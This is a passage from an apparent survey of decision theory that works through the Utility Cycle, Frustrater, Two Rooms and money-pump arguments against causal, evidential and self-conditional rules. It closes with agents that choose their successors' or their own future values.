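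Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are at least somewhat predictable, even when others can take advantage of it. They cite an online program that has reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly. A causal decision theorist who insists that the buyer must be unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow causal decision theory.

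### The Utility Cycle

Gallow's Utility Cycle example causes trouble for self-conditional theorists too. A chooser must take one of three boxes, whose contents depend on which one a predictor expected her to take. A negative number is a bill she would have to pay.

| Box taken | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B | Predictor foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
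| C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is 80% reliable, and each of the two possible errors has a 10% chance.

Let a, b and c be the chooser's probabilities of taking each box. Her probability that the predictor foresaw A is 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c. Since a + b + c = 1, this equals 0.1 + 0.7a. Her probabilities for the other two predictions are 0.1 + 0.7b and 0.1 + 0.7c. The causal expected value of A is therefore

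U(A) = 100(0.1 + 0.7c) − 100(0.1 + 0.7b) = 70(c − b)

and in the same way

U(B) = 70(a − c)

U(C) = 70(b − a)

When all three boxes are available, the best one depends on what she expects to do, and none of them is ratifiable. For example, someone who has just taken A values A at 0 and B at 70.

Now suppose that C isn't available. Then c = 0 and b = 1 − a, so

U(A) = 70a − 70

U(B) = 70a

B is worth 70 more than A at every value of a. By the same reasoning, C is worth 70 more than B when A isn't available, and A is worth 70 more than C when B isn't available. Her preferences between pairs of boxes form a cycle, like the coffee drinker's, although all she wants is money.

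These verdicts depend only on Minimal CDT, which says that if one of two options is better from both standpoints, the chooser must take it. Besides the philosophers already mentioned, Gallow says that Ralph Wedgwood and David Barnett accept it, as do Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce, who think that agents should deliberate until their beliefs settle. The self-conditional rule gives the same verdicts, since only B is ratifiable in a choice between A and B. Weirich's rule gives them too, because someone who takes B would not prefer A, so the objection to A doesn't lead back to A.

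### Adding a box and changing the order

A diner who chooses steak over chicken, then switches to chicken on hearing that the restaurant also has fish, violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Gallow's version of this principle, if X is impermissible in a choice between X and Y, then X is also impermissible in a choice among X, Y and Z.

Each box in the Utility Cycle is impermissible in a choice against one of the others. Minimal CDT therefore violates the principle if any box is permissible when all three are available. One way to avoid the violation is to say that none of the three is permissible. Gallow notes that Harper says this about similar decisions, and a strict self-conditional theorist has to say it here.

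A second principle is what Gallow calls normal-form extensive-form equivalence. If it is permissible to pass over X when choosing among X, Y and Z, then it should also be permissible to pass over X when the chooser must first take it or leave it, and then choose between Y and Z if she leaves it. Gallow applies this principle only if the chooser is certain that she will remain rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected.

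Suppose the chooser must first take or leave A. If she leaves it, she will choose between B and C, and will take C. Her first choice is in effect between A and C, so Minimal CDT requires her to take A. Suppose instead that she must first take or leave B. If she leaves it, she will choose between A and C, and will take A. Her first choice is in effect between B and A, so Minimal CDT requires her to take B.

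Suppose she chooses among all three boxes at once. If B is permissible, she may pass over A, so by the second principle she should be allowed to leave A in the first sequence. If B isn't permissible but some other box is, she may pass over B, so she should be allowed to leave B in the second sequence. Minimal CDT forbids her to do either.

She will even pay $60 to face the offers in one order rather than the other. If she pays, the sequence begins with B and she ends up with B. If she doesn't, it begins with A and she ends up with A. Paying is worth 70a − 60 to her and not paying is worth 70a − 70, where a is now her probability of ending up with A. But she could have had B for free by not paying, turning down A and then taking B over C.

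The last version is the simplest. The chooser names a box, and an assistant who is about to fetch it offers to switch to another one for $60. The assistant will switch from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, and the chooser can't ask for the remaining box. The predictor has tried to foresee which box the assistant will finally take. If she named A, her options look like this:

| Standpoint | Value of keeping A | Value of paying $60 for B |
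|---|---|---|
| Having kept A | 0 | 10 |
| Having paid for B | −70 | −60 |

Paying is better in both rows, so anyone who accepts Minimal CDT pays. She also pays if she named B or C, so knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help her. After she switches, her new box has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of holding $100 and a 10% chance of holding a bill for $100. The box is worth $0 on average, so she has lost the $60 fee. An evidential decision theorist expects $0 from keeping A and −$60 from switching, and so keeps A.

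A theorist who calls the three-way choice a dilemma can avoid violating the first two principles but cannot prevent this loss. Even if no first choice was permissible, once the chooser has named a box, Minimal CDT requires her to pay. It also seems harder to blame her circumstances than in Newcomb's problem, because whichever box she ends up with, she could have had that box with the same contents by naming it first and refusing to switch.

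### Gallow's two replies

Gallow accepts Minimal CDT and wants to keep both principles. The reply depends on when a smaller decision is a "subdecision" of a larger one, so that a verdict about the smaller decision bears on the larger. The natural test is whether, for each option in the smaller decision, the chooser assigns the same value to it in each state, and the same probability to each state given that option, as in the larger decision. By that test, the choice between A and B is a subdecision of the choice among all three boxes.

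Gallow adds a condition called No New Cycles, which requires that the extra options not create a cycle of pairwise preferences with the original ones. On Gallow's view, C gives the chooser a new reason to prefer A to B, since she prefers A to C and C to B. C is therefore a relevant alternative, and neither principle applies to the Utility Cycle.

Gallow considers two other ways to restrict the principles. The first requires the chooser's probabilities of taking each option to be the same in both decisions. But in the smaller decision she is certain she won't take the missing option, so the principles would never apply to someone who thought she might take every option in the larger one. The second requires the states to have the same unconditional probabilities in both decisions. But those probabilities change as she makes up her mind, so deliberating can, oddly, replace one decision with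 another.

Even with Gallow's condition, orthodox causal decision theory violates the first principle. Suppose there are three boxes, F, F* and G, and a predictor who is 80% reliable. If the predictor foresaw F or F*, both of those boxes hold $50 and G is empty. If the predictor foresaw G, G holds $60 and the others are empty. A chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take any of the three boxes values F at $30 and G at $24. Without F*, if she thinks she is equally likely to take F or G, she values F at $25 and G at $30. So she may take F when there are three boxes but not when there are two, and no cycle of preferences explains the difference.

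No New Cycles is convenient for defenders of Minimal CDT, because it does not apply the principles in exactly the cases where Minimal CDT would violate them. The reason given for it also assumes that the pairwise preferences are rational, which a critic will dispute. But Gallow doesn't claim that it addresses the $60.

Gallow compares the loss of money to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each choose rationally together ruin a shared resource. If a person can't bind her later self, her earlier and later selves are like separate agents who can't coordinate. Each can choose rationally and still contribute to a foreseeable loss. Gallow adds that evidentialists also lose money in some sequences, such as when they pay to keep Oliver quiet.

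Schwarz agrees that the chooser's loss doesn't show she is irrational, but he rejects the comparison to a tragedy of the commons because he thinks one can't arise among people who all care only about the total good. Both stages of the chooser want the largest total payoff. This objection may be too quick, because agents with the same goal can still work against each other if their beliefs differ. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer describes a variant of Newcomb Insurance in which the two stages share a goal but have different beliefs about the prediction, and their choices together can lead to a sure loss.

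Schwarz explains that the case resembles Newcomb's problem more than it seems to. Suppose a causal decision theorist and an evidential decision theorist both name box A first, and the predictor correctly foresees everything they will do. The causalist will switch to box B, so her A holds a bill for $100 that she would have to pay, and her B is empty. The evidentialist will keep A, so his A is empty and his B holds $100. The causalist is right that switching will improve her position, because the predictor has put a bill in the box she is about to give up.

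This explains why she pays, but it doesn't answer Gallow's complaint that she could have had B for free by naming it first. Schwarz replies that no first choice is stable for someone who knows she will switch. If she considers whole plans, the only stable state is to be undecided among the three plans of naming a box and keeping it. Once she has named a box, keeping it is no longer acceptable. This doesn't worry Schwarz, since the chooser didn't make a rational choice at the first stage. A resolute chooser could carry out one of the three plans and never pay.

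### The Frustrater and Two Rooms

*Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells 2017) introduced a case called the Frustrater, which has an attractive safe option. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The two boxes together contain $100. If a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take A, the $100 is in B, and if the predictor foresaw B, it is in A. If the predictor foresaw the envelope, each box contains $50.

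Whatever the agent believes, the causal expected values of the two boxes add to $100. At least one box therefore has an expected value of $50 or more, so causal decision theory never recommends the envelope, even though an agent who takes a box will probably find it empty.

The envelope isn't ratifiable, because someone who has taken it should think that each box probably contains $50. The boxes aren't ratifiable either. Weirich's rule selects the envelope by the same reasoning that led the buyer to keep his dollar. But Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, combine this case with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to defend both taking the envelope and taking the dominant option in Newcomb's problem.

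Some philosophers don't share the intuition that the agent should take the envelope, so Spencer adds an earlier choice. In Two Rooms (which Solomon also calls Two Doors), the agent gets $35 if she enters the first room and faces the Frustrater if she enters the second. An agent who knows that she follows causal decision theory expects to take one of the boxes in the second room, and if the predictor is nearly perfect, she should expect to get almost nothing there. In Spencer's less extreme example, the second room is worth $26 to her. In both cases she takes the $35, although she could have entered the second room and taken the envelope for a certain $40.

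Spencer's argument rests on the Guaranteed Principle. Under this principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision in which she knows that some option would give her a certain sum to one in which she knows that every option would give her a particular smaller sum. In the second room, she knows that some option would give her $40, while in the first she knows that every option would give her $35. The argument doesn't rest on the agent's $5 loss, because Spencer thinks that a perfectly rational agent can be exploited over time, as in the variant of Newcomb Insurance.

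The principle follows from the idea that rational agents never prefer to have fewer options. A room that contained only the envelope would be better than $35, and adding the boxes shouldn't make it worse. Spencer accepts that someone who expects to choose badly might reasonably want fewer options. For example, a person with a brain lesion that makes her pick terrible options should stay out of rooms that contain them. But a perfectly rational agent doesn't need to protect herself from her own choices. A causal decision theorist who enters the first room is protecting herself in this way, and Spencer thinks her mistake is the disposition that makes this protection necessary.

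Suppose the agent thinks that A and B are equally likely to contain the $100. If she evaluates whole plans causally, then at both the earlier and the later stage she values entering the second room and taking either box at $50, so she ranks every plan to enter the second room above the $35. The comparison with a tragedy of the commons doesn't help here, because her rankings at the two stages agree. She enters the first room anyway because, when choosing a room, she treats her later choice as something to predict.

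If she could choose a whole plan at the start, causal decision theory would therefore recommend entering the second room. Spencer thinks that such plans aren't real options, and that she can choose only what to do now. *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case with two boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The agent can take a box immediately, or accept $1,000 and take a box in five minutes. An agent who follows causal decision theory turns down the $1,000, and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way.

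### A causalist who plays safe

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that these cases show only that people dislike risk. Standard causal decision theory is neutral about risk, but Lara Buchak has developed a version that isn't. It starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Solomon uses r(p) = p², which weights improvements by less than their probabilities.

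Suppose the agent in the Frustrater thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor foresaw the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Each box then gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100. Its risk-weighted value is

0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

This is less than 40, so she takes the envelope. Causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can instead reply that the envelope's appeal comes from the same mistake that leads people to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a higher expected value.

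Solomon points out that risk aversion makes taking the envelope permissible only if the agent has certain beliefs. If she is sure enough that the predictor foresaw her taking the envelope, she will think each box probably contains $50 and prefer a box. Solomon also considers what happens if she deliberates until her beliefs settle, assuming the predictor is right 90% of the time. She ends up about 85% confident that she will take the envelope and about 7% confident that she will take each box, and all three options seem equally good to her.

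Solomon thinks this answers Two Rooms as well, since a causalist who takes the envelope can expect $40 from the second room. But when her beliefs settle, she still thinks there is a 15% chance that she will take a box, which would probably be empty. With the same risk weighting applied to the whole room, it is worth only about $30 to her, so she still prefers the $35. If she became certain that she would take the envelope, each box would have a risk-weighted value of $45.25, and the envelope would no longer look best.

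Solomon's reply would work if a more risk-averse agent or a less reliable predictor made taking the envelope stable. With r(p) = p², this requires the predictor to be right less than about 77% of the time about people who take the envelope. If the predictor is perfect, no amount of risk aversion is enough, because anyone who is certain of taking the envelope is also certain that each box contains $50. Solomon admits that causalists who reject risk aversion can't use this defence, and that it isn't obvious how they could explain away the intuition in favour of the second room.

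Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that a buyer who can't settle on exact probabilities could be cautious by considering several probability distributions and judging each option by the one that is worst for it. On one distribution B1 is probably empty, and on another B2 probably is, so he buys neither. He would still take M in Newcomb's problem, because M is better on every distribution. Borchert applies imprecise credences to the Frustrater and thinks the same reasoning may apply to the two-box offer.

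Neither risk aversion nor judging by the worst distribution prevents the loss in the Utility Cycle. With Solomon's risk function, someone who has kept A values paying $60 to switch from A to B at −15 and keeping A at −18. For someone who has switched, the values are −78 and −95. Paying is better in both cases, so the risk-averse chooser pays. The buyer who judges by the worst distribution also pays if the distributions he considers correspond to different degrees of confidence that he will switch, because paying has the higher expected value on every one of them and therefore the higher minimum.

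## Whether a foreseeable loss shows that a rule is irrational

Causal decision theorists can admit all of these losses and still deny that the losses show anything wrong with their theory. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that the theory is wrong because some sequences of choices guarantee a loss for anyone who follows it.

A foreseeable loss shows that a rule is irrational only if several assumptions hold. The chooser must end up with less than it could have had, whatever the facts turn out to be, and must have been able to foresee this. The better result must have been available in a sense that makes missing it a mistake. And the mistake must come from the rule rather than from the situation or the chooser's beliefs.

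When causal decision theorists rank options, they ignore what an option is evidence for unless the option would cause it, but once they have acted, they have to use that same evidence in their next decision. Ahmed thinks this is a mistake, and blames it on the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own possible acts, from which evidence that any observer could see is irrelevant or invisible.

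### If every rule has such a case

It makes little sense to fault a decision rule for a problem that every other rule has too. In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), Gerard Rothfus raises the possibility that dynamic inconsistency is such a problem. The charges of dynamic inconsistency against causal and evidential decision theory rest on assumptions about what the chooser believes. Under those assumptions, according to Rothfus, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge.

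In an earlier talk with the same title, Rothfus (2018) used an example from Skyrms to argue that evidentialists are hardly more consistent than causalists. Oliver's story can illustrate the evidentialist's inconsistency. Before she hears what is in the boxes, she judges it best to plan to take L whatever she hears, but once she has heard, she takes M.

The forthcoming *Deference and Decision* gives a related result about two principles, both stated in its abstract on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople. The first forbids you to rely on how good things would be in circumstances that your evidence rules out. The second requires you to act now as you know you would act if you were better informed. No theory that agrees with causal and evidential decision theory whenever those two theories agree with each other can satisfy both principles.

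Newcomb's problem raises a difficulty for each theory. The evidentialist takes L even though she knows that she would take M if she learned the prediction, whatever it was. The causalist avoids that, but if the predictor is perfect, he has to consider what M would be worth if the predictor had foreseen L, a combination he knows won't occur.

These results are less damaging to money-pump arguments than they look, because dynamic inconsistency needn't leave an agent worse off. In Schwarz's two-button example, an agent who abandons her plan halfway gets $12 instead of $10. The results also allow for theories that are consistent in many cases. Schwarz's permissive rule keeps approving a plan that passes its test, provided no relevant news arrives. Either that rule violates one of Rothfus's postulates, or the inconsistency arises in problems that Schwarz sets aside, or Schwarz and Rothfus mean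 different things by consistency. Anyone who agrees with Neal that a deliberating agent couldn't have the beliefs these cases require can reject the general result along with the original charges.

Still, money-pump arguments need to establish which agents can't be money-pumped. The Dutch book argument holds that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and a converse theorem shows that no such set exists against people who obey those laws. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, concede that money-pump arguments need an analogue of this theorem. Without one, a money pump shows that following a rule has a drawback, which still has to be compared with the drawbacks of the alternatives.

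Comparing average winnings won't settle the matter. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, points out that for almost any pair of theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other, and describes a sequence of choices in which evidentialists predictably do worse than causalists. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces the result in Spencer's Two Rooms to the fact that causalists usually value present acts differently from future ones. He suggests a version of the theory without this difference, which satisfies Spencer's Guaranteed Principle in that problem. This doesn't provide a converse theorem, because it doesn't show that the new version avoids foreseeable losses in every other problem.

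### Expecting to be rational after a mistake

Requiring the chooser to foresee the loss causes a different problem, because the chooser must then predict their own later choices, including some that a rational person would never face.

For twenty years, the main argument against foresighted people with cyclic preferences used an exploiter who repeats any offer they refuse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, explain what is wrong with it. The coffee drinker starts with A and will get three offers. The exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, moving to the next trade only when the drinker accepts the current one. The drinker will always accept the last offer, because every trade is for something they prefer. Working backwards from there gives the following.

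| Offer | Final result of accepting | Final result of refusing | Foresighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: C for A | A⁻ | B | accept |
| Second, if they accepted the first: B for C | A⁻ | B | accept |
| Second, if they refused the first: C for A | B | C | accept |

So the drinker makes all three trades and pays to get A back. But the top row is right only if refusing the first offer would lead to B, and the argument implies that refusing would be irrational. If the drinker can't count on choosing well after an irrational refusal, they can't conclude that refusing is worse.

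Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also test the assumption that the first refusal is rational, and find no contradiction. The drinker would then remain rational and end up with B. Accepting might now be irrational, and the drinker might expect it to lead to C. Since the drinker prefers B to C, refusing makes sense on these assumptions, and the drinker loses nothing.

The Upfront Money Pump, which offers A⁻ first, then B, then C, avoids this problem because we can prove that refusing A⁻ is irrational without assuming that anyone stays rational after an irrational choice. If refusing A⁻ were rational, the drinker would reach the second offer without having made a mistake, and would still trust their later judgement. If refusing B were rational too, they would reach the third offer and take C. But they prefer B to C, so refusing B is irrational, and they would take B at the second offer. Since they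 prefer A⁻ to B, refusing A⁻ is also irrational.

Accepting A⁻ might also be irrational, leaving the drinker with no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that nothing rules out accepting, which is sensible for anyone who expects to take B otherwise. They also show that if the drinker would pay one more cent for each preferred coffee, however much they were already paying, a long enough series of offers would lead them to pay slightly more than $1,000,000 at the first offer.

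Tom Dougherty proposed a money pump that doesn't use backward induction. His trader starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and will get all three offers whatever she does. She prefers to accept each one regardless of her other choices, so she ends up with the units she started with, less a payment. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that the argument works only for goods that come in units, and only if her preference for an extra unit doesn't depend on how many she has. The argument also assumes that accepting one trade won't affect how she responds to the next.

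All of this concerns cyclic preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave open whether being exploitable shows that those preferences are irrational.

### News that reverses a preference

Elga and Gustafsson use the same sort of proof against people who dislike ambiguous evidence. Daniel Ellsberg's urns are the standard example. In one urn, half the balls are red and half are black. A second urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than on the second, whether they are betting on red or on black.

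Suppose an agent is about to draw a ball from each urn and will be told whether the two balls match. If they match, a bet on red from the first urn pays in the same circumstances as a bet on red from the second, so the agent no longer has any reason to prefer one to the other. The same is true of the two bets on black.

If the balls don't match, a bet on red from the first urn is equivalent to a bet on black from the second, and a bet on black from the first is equivalent to a bet on red from the second. Preferring first-urn red to second-urn red would then mean preferring second-urn black to first-urn black, so at least one of the two original preferences must disappear or reverse.

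So for one colour, the bettor starts out strictly preferring the first urn and knows that either answer will remove that preference. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal. Their proof assumes that the bettor's preferences are transitive and complete, where completeness means that the bettor either prefers one of any two bets or is indifferent between them. It also assumes Learning Elimination, their principle that payoffs in circumstances the evidence has ruled out no longer matter.

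To turn a reversal into a loss, let X be the bet the agent prefers now, and let Y be the bet that will look at least as good as X whichever answer the agent hears. The agent starts with X⁻, which is X minus a small cost. They can pay a further small amount to stop there. Otherwise they hear the answer and can then swap X⁻ for Y.

If declining to pay is rational, an agent who declines will still be rational after hearing the answer. They will then swap, because Y will be at least as good as X and therefore better than X⁻. But if the further payment is small enough, the agent would rather make it than end up with Y. So they pay, although they could have kept X⁻ by declining and then refusing to swap. Elga and Gustafsson conclude that such people throw away utility in the way that people who choose dominated strategies do, which Ellsberg had denied.

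Evidentialists' preferences reverse in the same kind of way in Newcomb's problem. They prefer L now but will prefer M once they hear the prediction, whatever it is, so the evidentialist playing for Oliver gives up $60 rather than listen to him. Listening and then taking L would have yielded $60 more, whatever the predictor had predicted.

A self-conditional rule can't produce this reversal between two options, as long as the news is about states of nature and deciding to hear it isn't itself evidence about them. Let U_X(Y | E) be the value of Y to someone who has chosen X and learned that E is true. Then

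U_X(X) − U_X(Y) = P(E | X) · [U_X(X | E) − U_X(Y | E)] + P(not E | X) · [U_X(X | not E) − U_X(Y | not E)]

If X will fail the test whichever answer comes, both brackets are negative. The left-hand side is then negative too, so X already fails the test before the answer comes.

Sometimes, though, deciding to hear the news is evidence about the facts, for instance when a predictor has foreseen who will ask. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) discusses such problems, in which both evidential decision theory and orthodox causal decision theory may forbid someone to accept free information. On plausible assumptions, a minimal version of the self-conditional rule does better.

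### The same offers in the Utility Cycle

Self-conditional theorists therefore have an answer to the argument from reversals, but not to the Upfront Money Pump, because it also works in Gallow's Utility Cycle. The chooser in that case wants only money, but in choices between just two boxes prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B.

Suppose she starts with B and receives three offers in sequence. The first is to keep B for a $60 fee, the second is to swap B for A, and the third is to swap B for C. Accepting any offer ends the series, and if she refuses all three, she keeps B without paying. The predictor has tried to foresee which box she will end up with, and she treats the prediction as 80% reliable throughout.

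| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Passes the self-conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, less $60 | A | accepting |
| 2 | A | C | accepting |
| 3 | C | B | accepting |

At the third offer, she chooses between C and B. If she has taken C, she values C at 0 and B at −70. If she has kept B, she values C at 70 and B at 0. So only C passes. The second offer has the same pattern, with A in place of C and C in place of B. At the first offer, if she has paid for B, she values paying at −60 and ending up with A at −70. If she has refused, she values paying at 10 and ending up with A at 0. Paying is better by 10 either way, so she pays. Anyone who accepts Minimal CDT has to agree with each of these choices, so orthodox causal decision theorists pay too.

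Schwarz's reply to the assistant's $60 offer was that the chooser had already made a mistake by naming a box, since no first choice was stable. He can't say that here, because one option passes the self-conditional test at each offer and the payment comes first, so she hasn't made an earlier mistake. If she considered complete plans instead, none would pass the test, but Schwarz thinks that she controls only her present choice.

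So the method does carry over, although it would show something different. In the coffee drinker's case, the preferences themselves seem to be at fault. The chooser in the Utility Cycle has ordinary desires, and the cycle comes from Minimal CDT, which many philosophers accept partly because it gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist would refuse to pay the fee because she expects an average of $0 from any box. But she has already given up $60 to avoid free information, so she is poorly placed to criticize Minimal CDT for this loss.

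### Rationality at a single time

In the comparison with the tragedy of the commons, Gallow accepts the loss but denies that any one choice was irrational. Hedden (2012) defends this kind of reply in general in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. He thinks that requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a time and depend only on what is in the agent's mind at that time.

A theory of what people ought to do should guide them, given what they believe. Hedden infers that an option must be something the agent can do and believes they can do, and that the agent's present beliefs and desires must determine which options they have. He argues that only decisions meet these conditions. I can decide now to refuse all three offers, but the later refusals depend on what I decide later, so refusing all three isn't one of my options. If sequences aren't options, "ought" doesn't apply to them, and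 nobody does wrong by failing to carry out the best one.

Hedden describes many preferences that lead people into what he calls tragic sequences, which they would at every moment prefer to replace with another sequence. In one example, a patient dislikes risk and cares only about future pain. A coin toss has already decided whether the patient will have an early course of surgery, with four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or a late course, with three hours of pain on Thursday. On Wednesday the patient will forget whether Tuesday's operation happened.

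A pill on Monday would shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes on the late one. The patient takes it because it narrows the gap between the best and worst cases and adds only one minute of pain on average. By Wednesday, any pain on Tuesday is in the past, and the late course is now the worse one. A second pill would add 30 minutes to the early course and take 30 minutes off the late one, so the patient takes that too. Together, the two pills add one minute of pain on either course.

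Hedden can partly agree with a critic who says that this patient has gone wrong somewhere. He denies only that the bad sequence makes the patient's preferences irrational, so something else might still make them irrational. He treats weakness of will in a similar way. A professor who expects to procrastinate should decline an invitation to write a paper, even though it would be better to accept and write it. The professor doesn't deserve criticism for declining, but may deserve it for lacking self-control, or for believing without good evidence that they lack it.

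Hedden's argument depends on whether the better alternative was available when the victim chose, not on how many choices the victim makes. It therefore applies even to the best money pumps, in which the victim pays at the first offer and makes no further choices. Nothing the coffee drinker can do now will make them turn down C later, so their only alternative to A⁻ is B, and they prefer A⁻. A resolute chooser would say that keeping A was available all along, but then has to explain what would make them stick to the plan at the third offer.

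Hedden's argument doesn't cover the first version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-box offer, in which the buyer makes a single choice and may buy nothing. If buying a box is a mistake there, the mistake occurs at a single time. A causalist has to defend buying on other grounds, by denying that an average loss calculated on the assumption that the buyer buys a box should count against buying. Hedden's argument helps the causalist only with the later version, in which the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday because he can't control what he will do on Tuesday.

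### When someone else makes the later choice

Hedden holds that the argument is the same if someone else makes the later choice, because people already have to treat their own future decisions as things to predict. *Against dynamic consistency*, by DiGiovanni, draws on Hedden's view to question whether rationality requires dynamic consistency at all. On this view, a person at different times is not, in principle, one unified decision-maker.

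People who reject the view need something that unites the person who chooses now with the person who chooses later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that large-scale, ongoing concerns could do this. It sets aside agents too fragmented over time to have such concerns, and says that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for them. It describes as puzzling the cases in which people have such concerns but serve them badly.

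If shared concerns are what matters, a successor could be close enough to its maker for a money pump to count against them, even if it is a new agent. The husband and wife with the joint bank account want the same money and follow the same rule, and between them they lose $0.20 that they could have kept. But it isn't obvious which of them has been irrational, since the wife predicted her husband's choice correctly and made the best of it. The complaint has to be that their rule leaves two people with the same aim with less money than a different rule would. That may be a good reason to want both of them to follow another rule, but it doesn't by itself show that either of them chose irrationally, which is harder to conclude about two people than about one.

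If a successor has concerns of its own, there may be no shared loss to complain about. Suppose someone gives money to a left-wing party, knowing that a right-wing neighbour will give the same amount to a right-wing one. Both would have preferred that neither gave, but that alone doesn't make the donor irrational. Hedden thinks the same is true of Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who signs away $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, knowing that at 60 he will give another $50,000 to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather neither donation took place.

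Unlike the wife or the nobleman, an agent that designs its successor may not have to take the later choices as given. Suppose the coffee drinker can build a successor that will certainly refuse every offer. They can then keep A for free by a decision they make now, and they prefer A to A⁻, so paying the fee would be a mistake even by Hedden's standards. With cyclic preferences, it isn't clear whether they should build a successor that keeps A or one that takes B or C, but any of the three would save them the fee. The chooser in the Utility Cycle could likewise build a successor that keeps B, which is $60 better than paying for B, whatever the predictor foresaw.

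## When the successor wants something different

The successors that would save the coffee drinker a fee are useful because of what they will do. An agent that can build a successor or edit itself may also be able to choose what the later agent will want. The choice is then decision-dependent, as in Bykvist's career case. Each row of the matrix now corresponds to a set of values, and each entry gives an option's worth by those values. We assume for now that the successor follows the same decision rule as its maker and has no interests of its own for the maker to consider.

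In choices where beliefs vary, a contestant who hasn't decided between L and M has beliefs that average the two rows. An agent that hasn't decided whether to change its values, however, still has the old ones, so its present standpoint is just the row for leaving them unchanged.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a choice that separates three simple rules. Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Conservation work allows some self-direction and would suit her well, while police work allows very little and would frustrate her. But police training would probably lead her to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her today. We also assume that by then she would prefer police work to conservation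 work.

The present-values rule evaluates every option by the agent's current values, so Aneri should take the conservation job. The self-conditional rule permits any change that the agent would endorse after making it, so she may take either job. A highest-satisfaction rule compares how well each option satisfies the values the agent would have after choosing it, so she should take the police job.

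Each rule can have unwelcome implications. If Aneri could take a pill that would make her delighted with any job, the highest-satisfaction rule would require her to take it. The self-conditional rule faces a problem in Pettigrew's example of Deborah, who carries a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at about age forty. The risk will be gone in three months, and she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't prefer any other child she could have had. The self-conditional rule therefore permits her to conceive now. Even apart from the child's interests, her later gladness seems a poor reason to do so.

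Under the present-values rule, Deborah should wait, but the rule also favours binding people against their later wishes. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, wants a tenth of his pension to go to charity, and knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Under the rule, he should sign an irrevocable agreement now. The rule can still allow some changes of values. Giang cares only for serious things but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. If that wish counts among his present values, the rule can lead him to spend time with a more light-hearted friend.

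### Four units for nothing

The self-conditional rule's tolerance can also lose the agent a lot of value. In an example invented for this report, an agent has values u and owns a good X. Under u, X is worth 10 and another good, Y, is worth 0. Under a second set of values, u′, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 10. The agent will get up to four offers, and refusing any of them ends the series. Accepting an offer brings a loss of 1 under both sets of values.

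The first offer is to change from u to u′. If the agent accepts and stops after swapping X for Y, it will have spent two units.

| Standpoint | Keeping u and X | Changing to u′ and swapping for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Values u | 10 | −2 |
| Values u′ | 0 | 8 |

Each option is better by the values the agent would have if it chose that option, so the self-conditional rule permits both. Suppose the agent changes, so that it now has u′ and owns X, and will pay to swap. The third offer is to change back to u. The matrix is the same as before with the names exchanged, so the rule again permits both options.

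| Offer | What the self-conditional rule permits | Values and good after accepting | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change to u′ | either | u′, X | 1 |
| 2. Swap X for Y | accepting only | u′, Y | 2 |
| 3. Change back to u | either | u, Y | 3 |
| 4. Swap Y for X | accepting only | u, X | 4 |

An agent that accepts all four offers ends with the values and the good it started with, but four units poorer. It has 6 by u when it could have had 10, and −4 by u′ when it could have had 0.

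The self-conditional rule permits this loss but doesn't require it, because the agent could have kept its values at the first offer or at the third. The objection is therefore weaker than in the Utility Cycle, where the rule requires the chooser to pay $60. It is more like John Broome's problem about Abraham, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac aren't equally good, but neither is better than the other. Abraham is then permitted to set out to sacrifice his son, and to turn back at the foot of the mountain. Each decision is defensible, but together they leave him worse off than if he had stayed at home, because he has damaged his son's trust.

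Foresight gives the agent only partial protection. If it is sure that it would go all the way round, it must refuse the first offer, because by u′ accepting is then worth −4 instead of 8. But the rule permits two things at the third offer, so knowing the rule doesn't tell the agent what it will do there. Let p be its probability of changing back. By u′, accepting the first offer is worth

8(1 − p) − 4p = 8 − 12p

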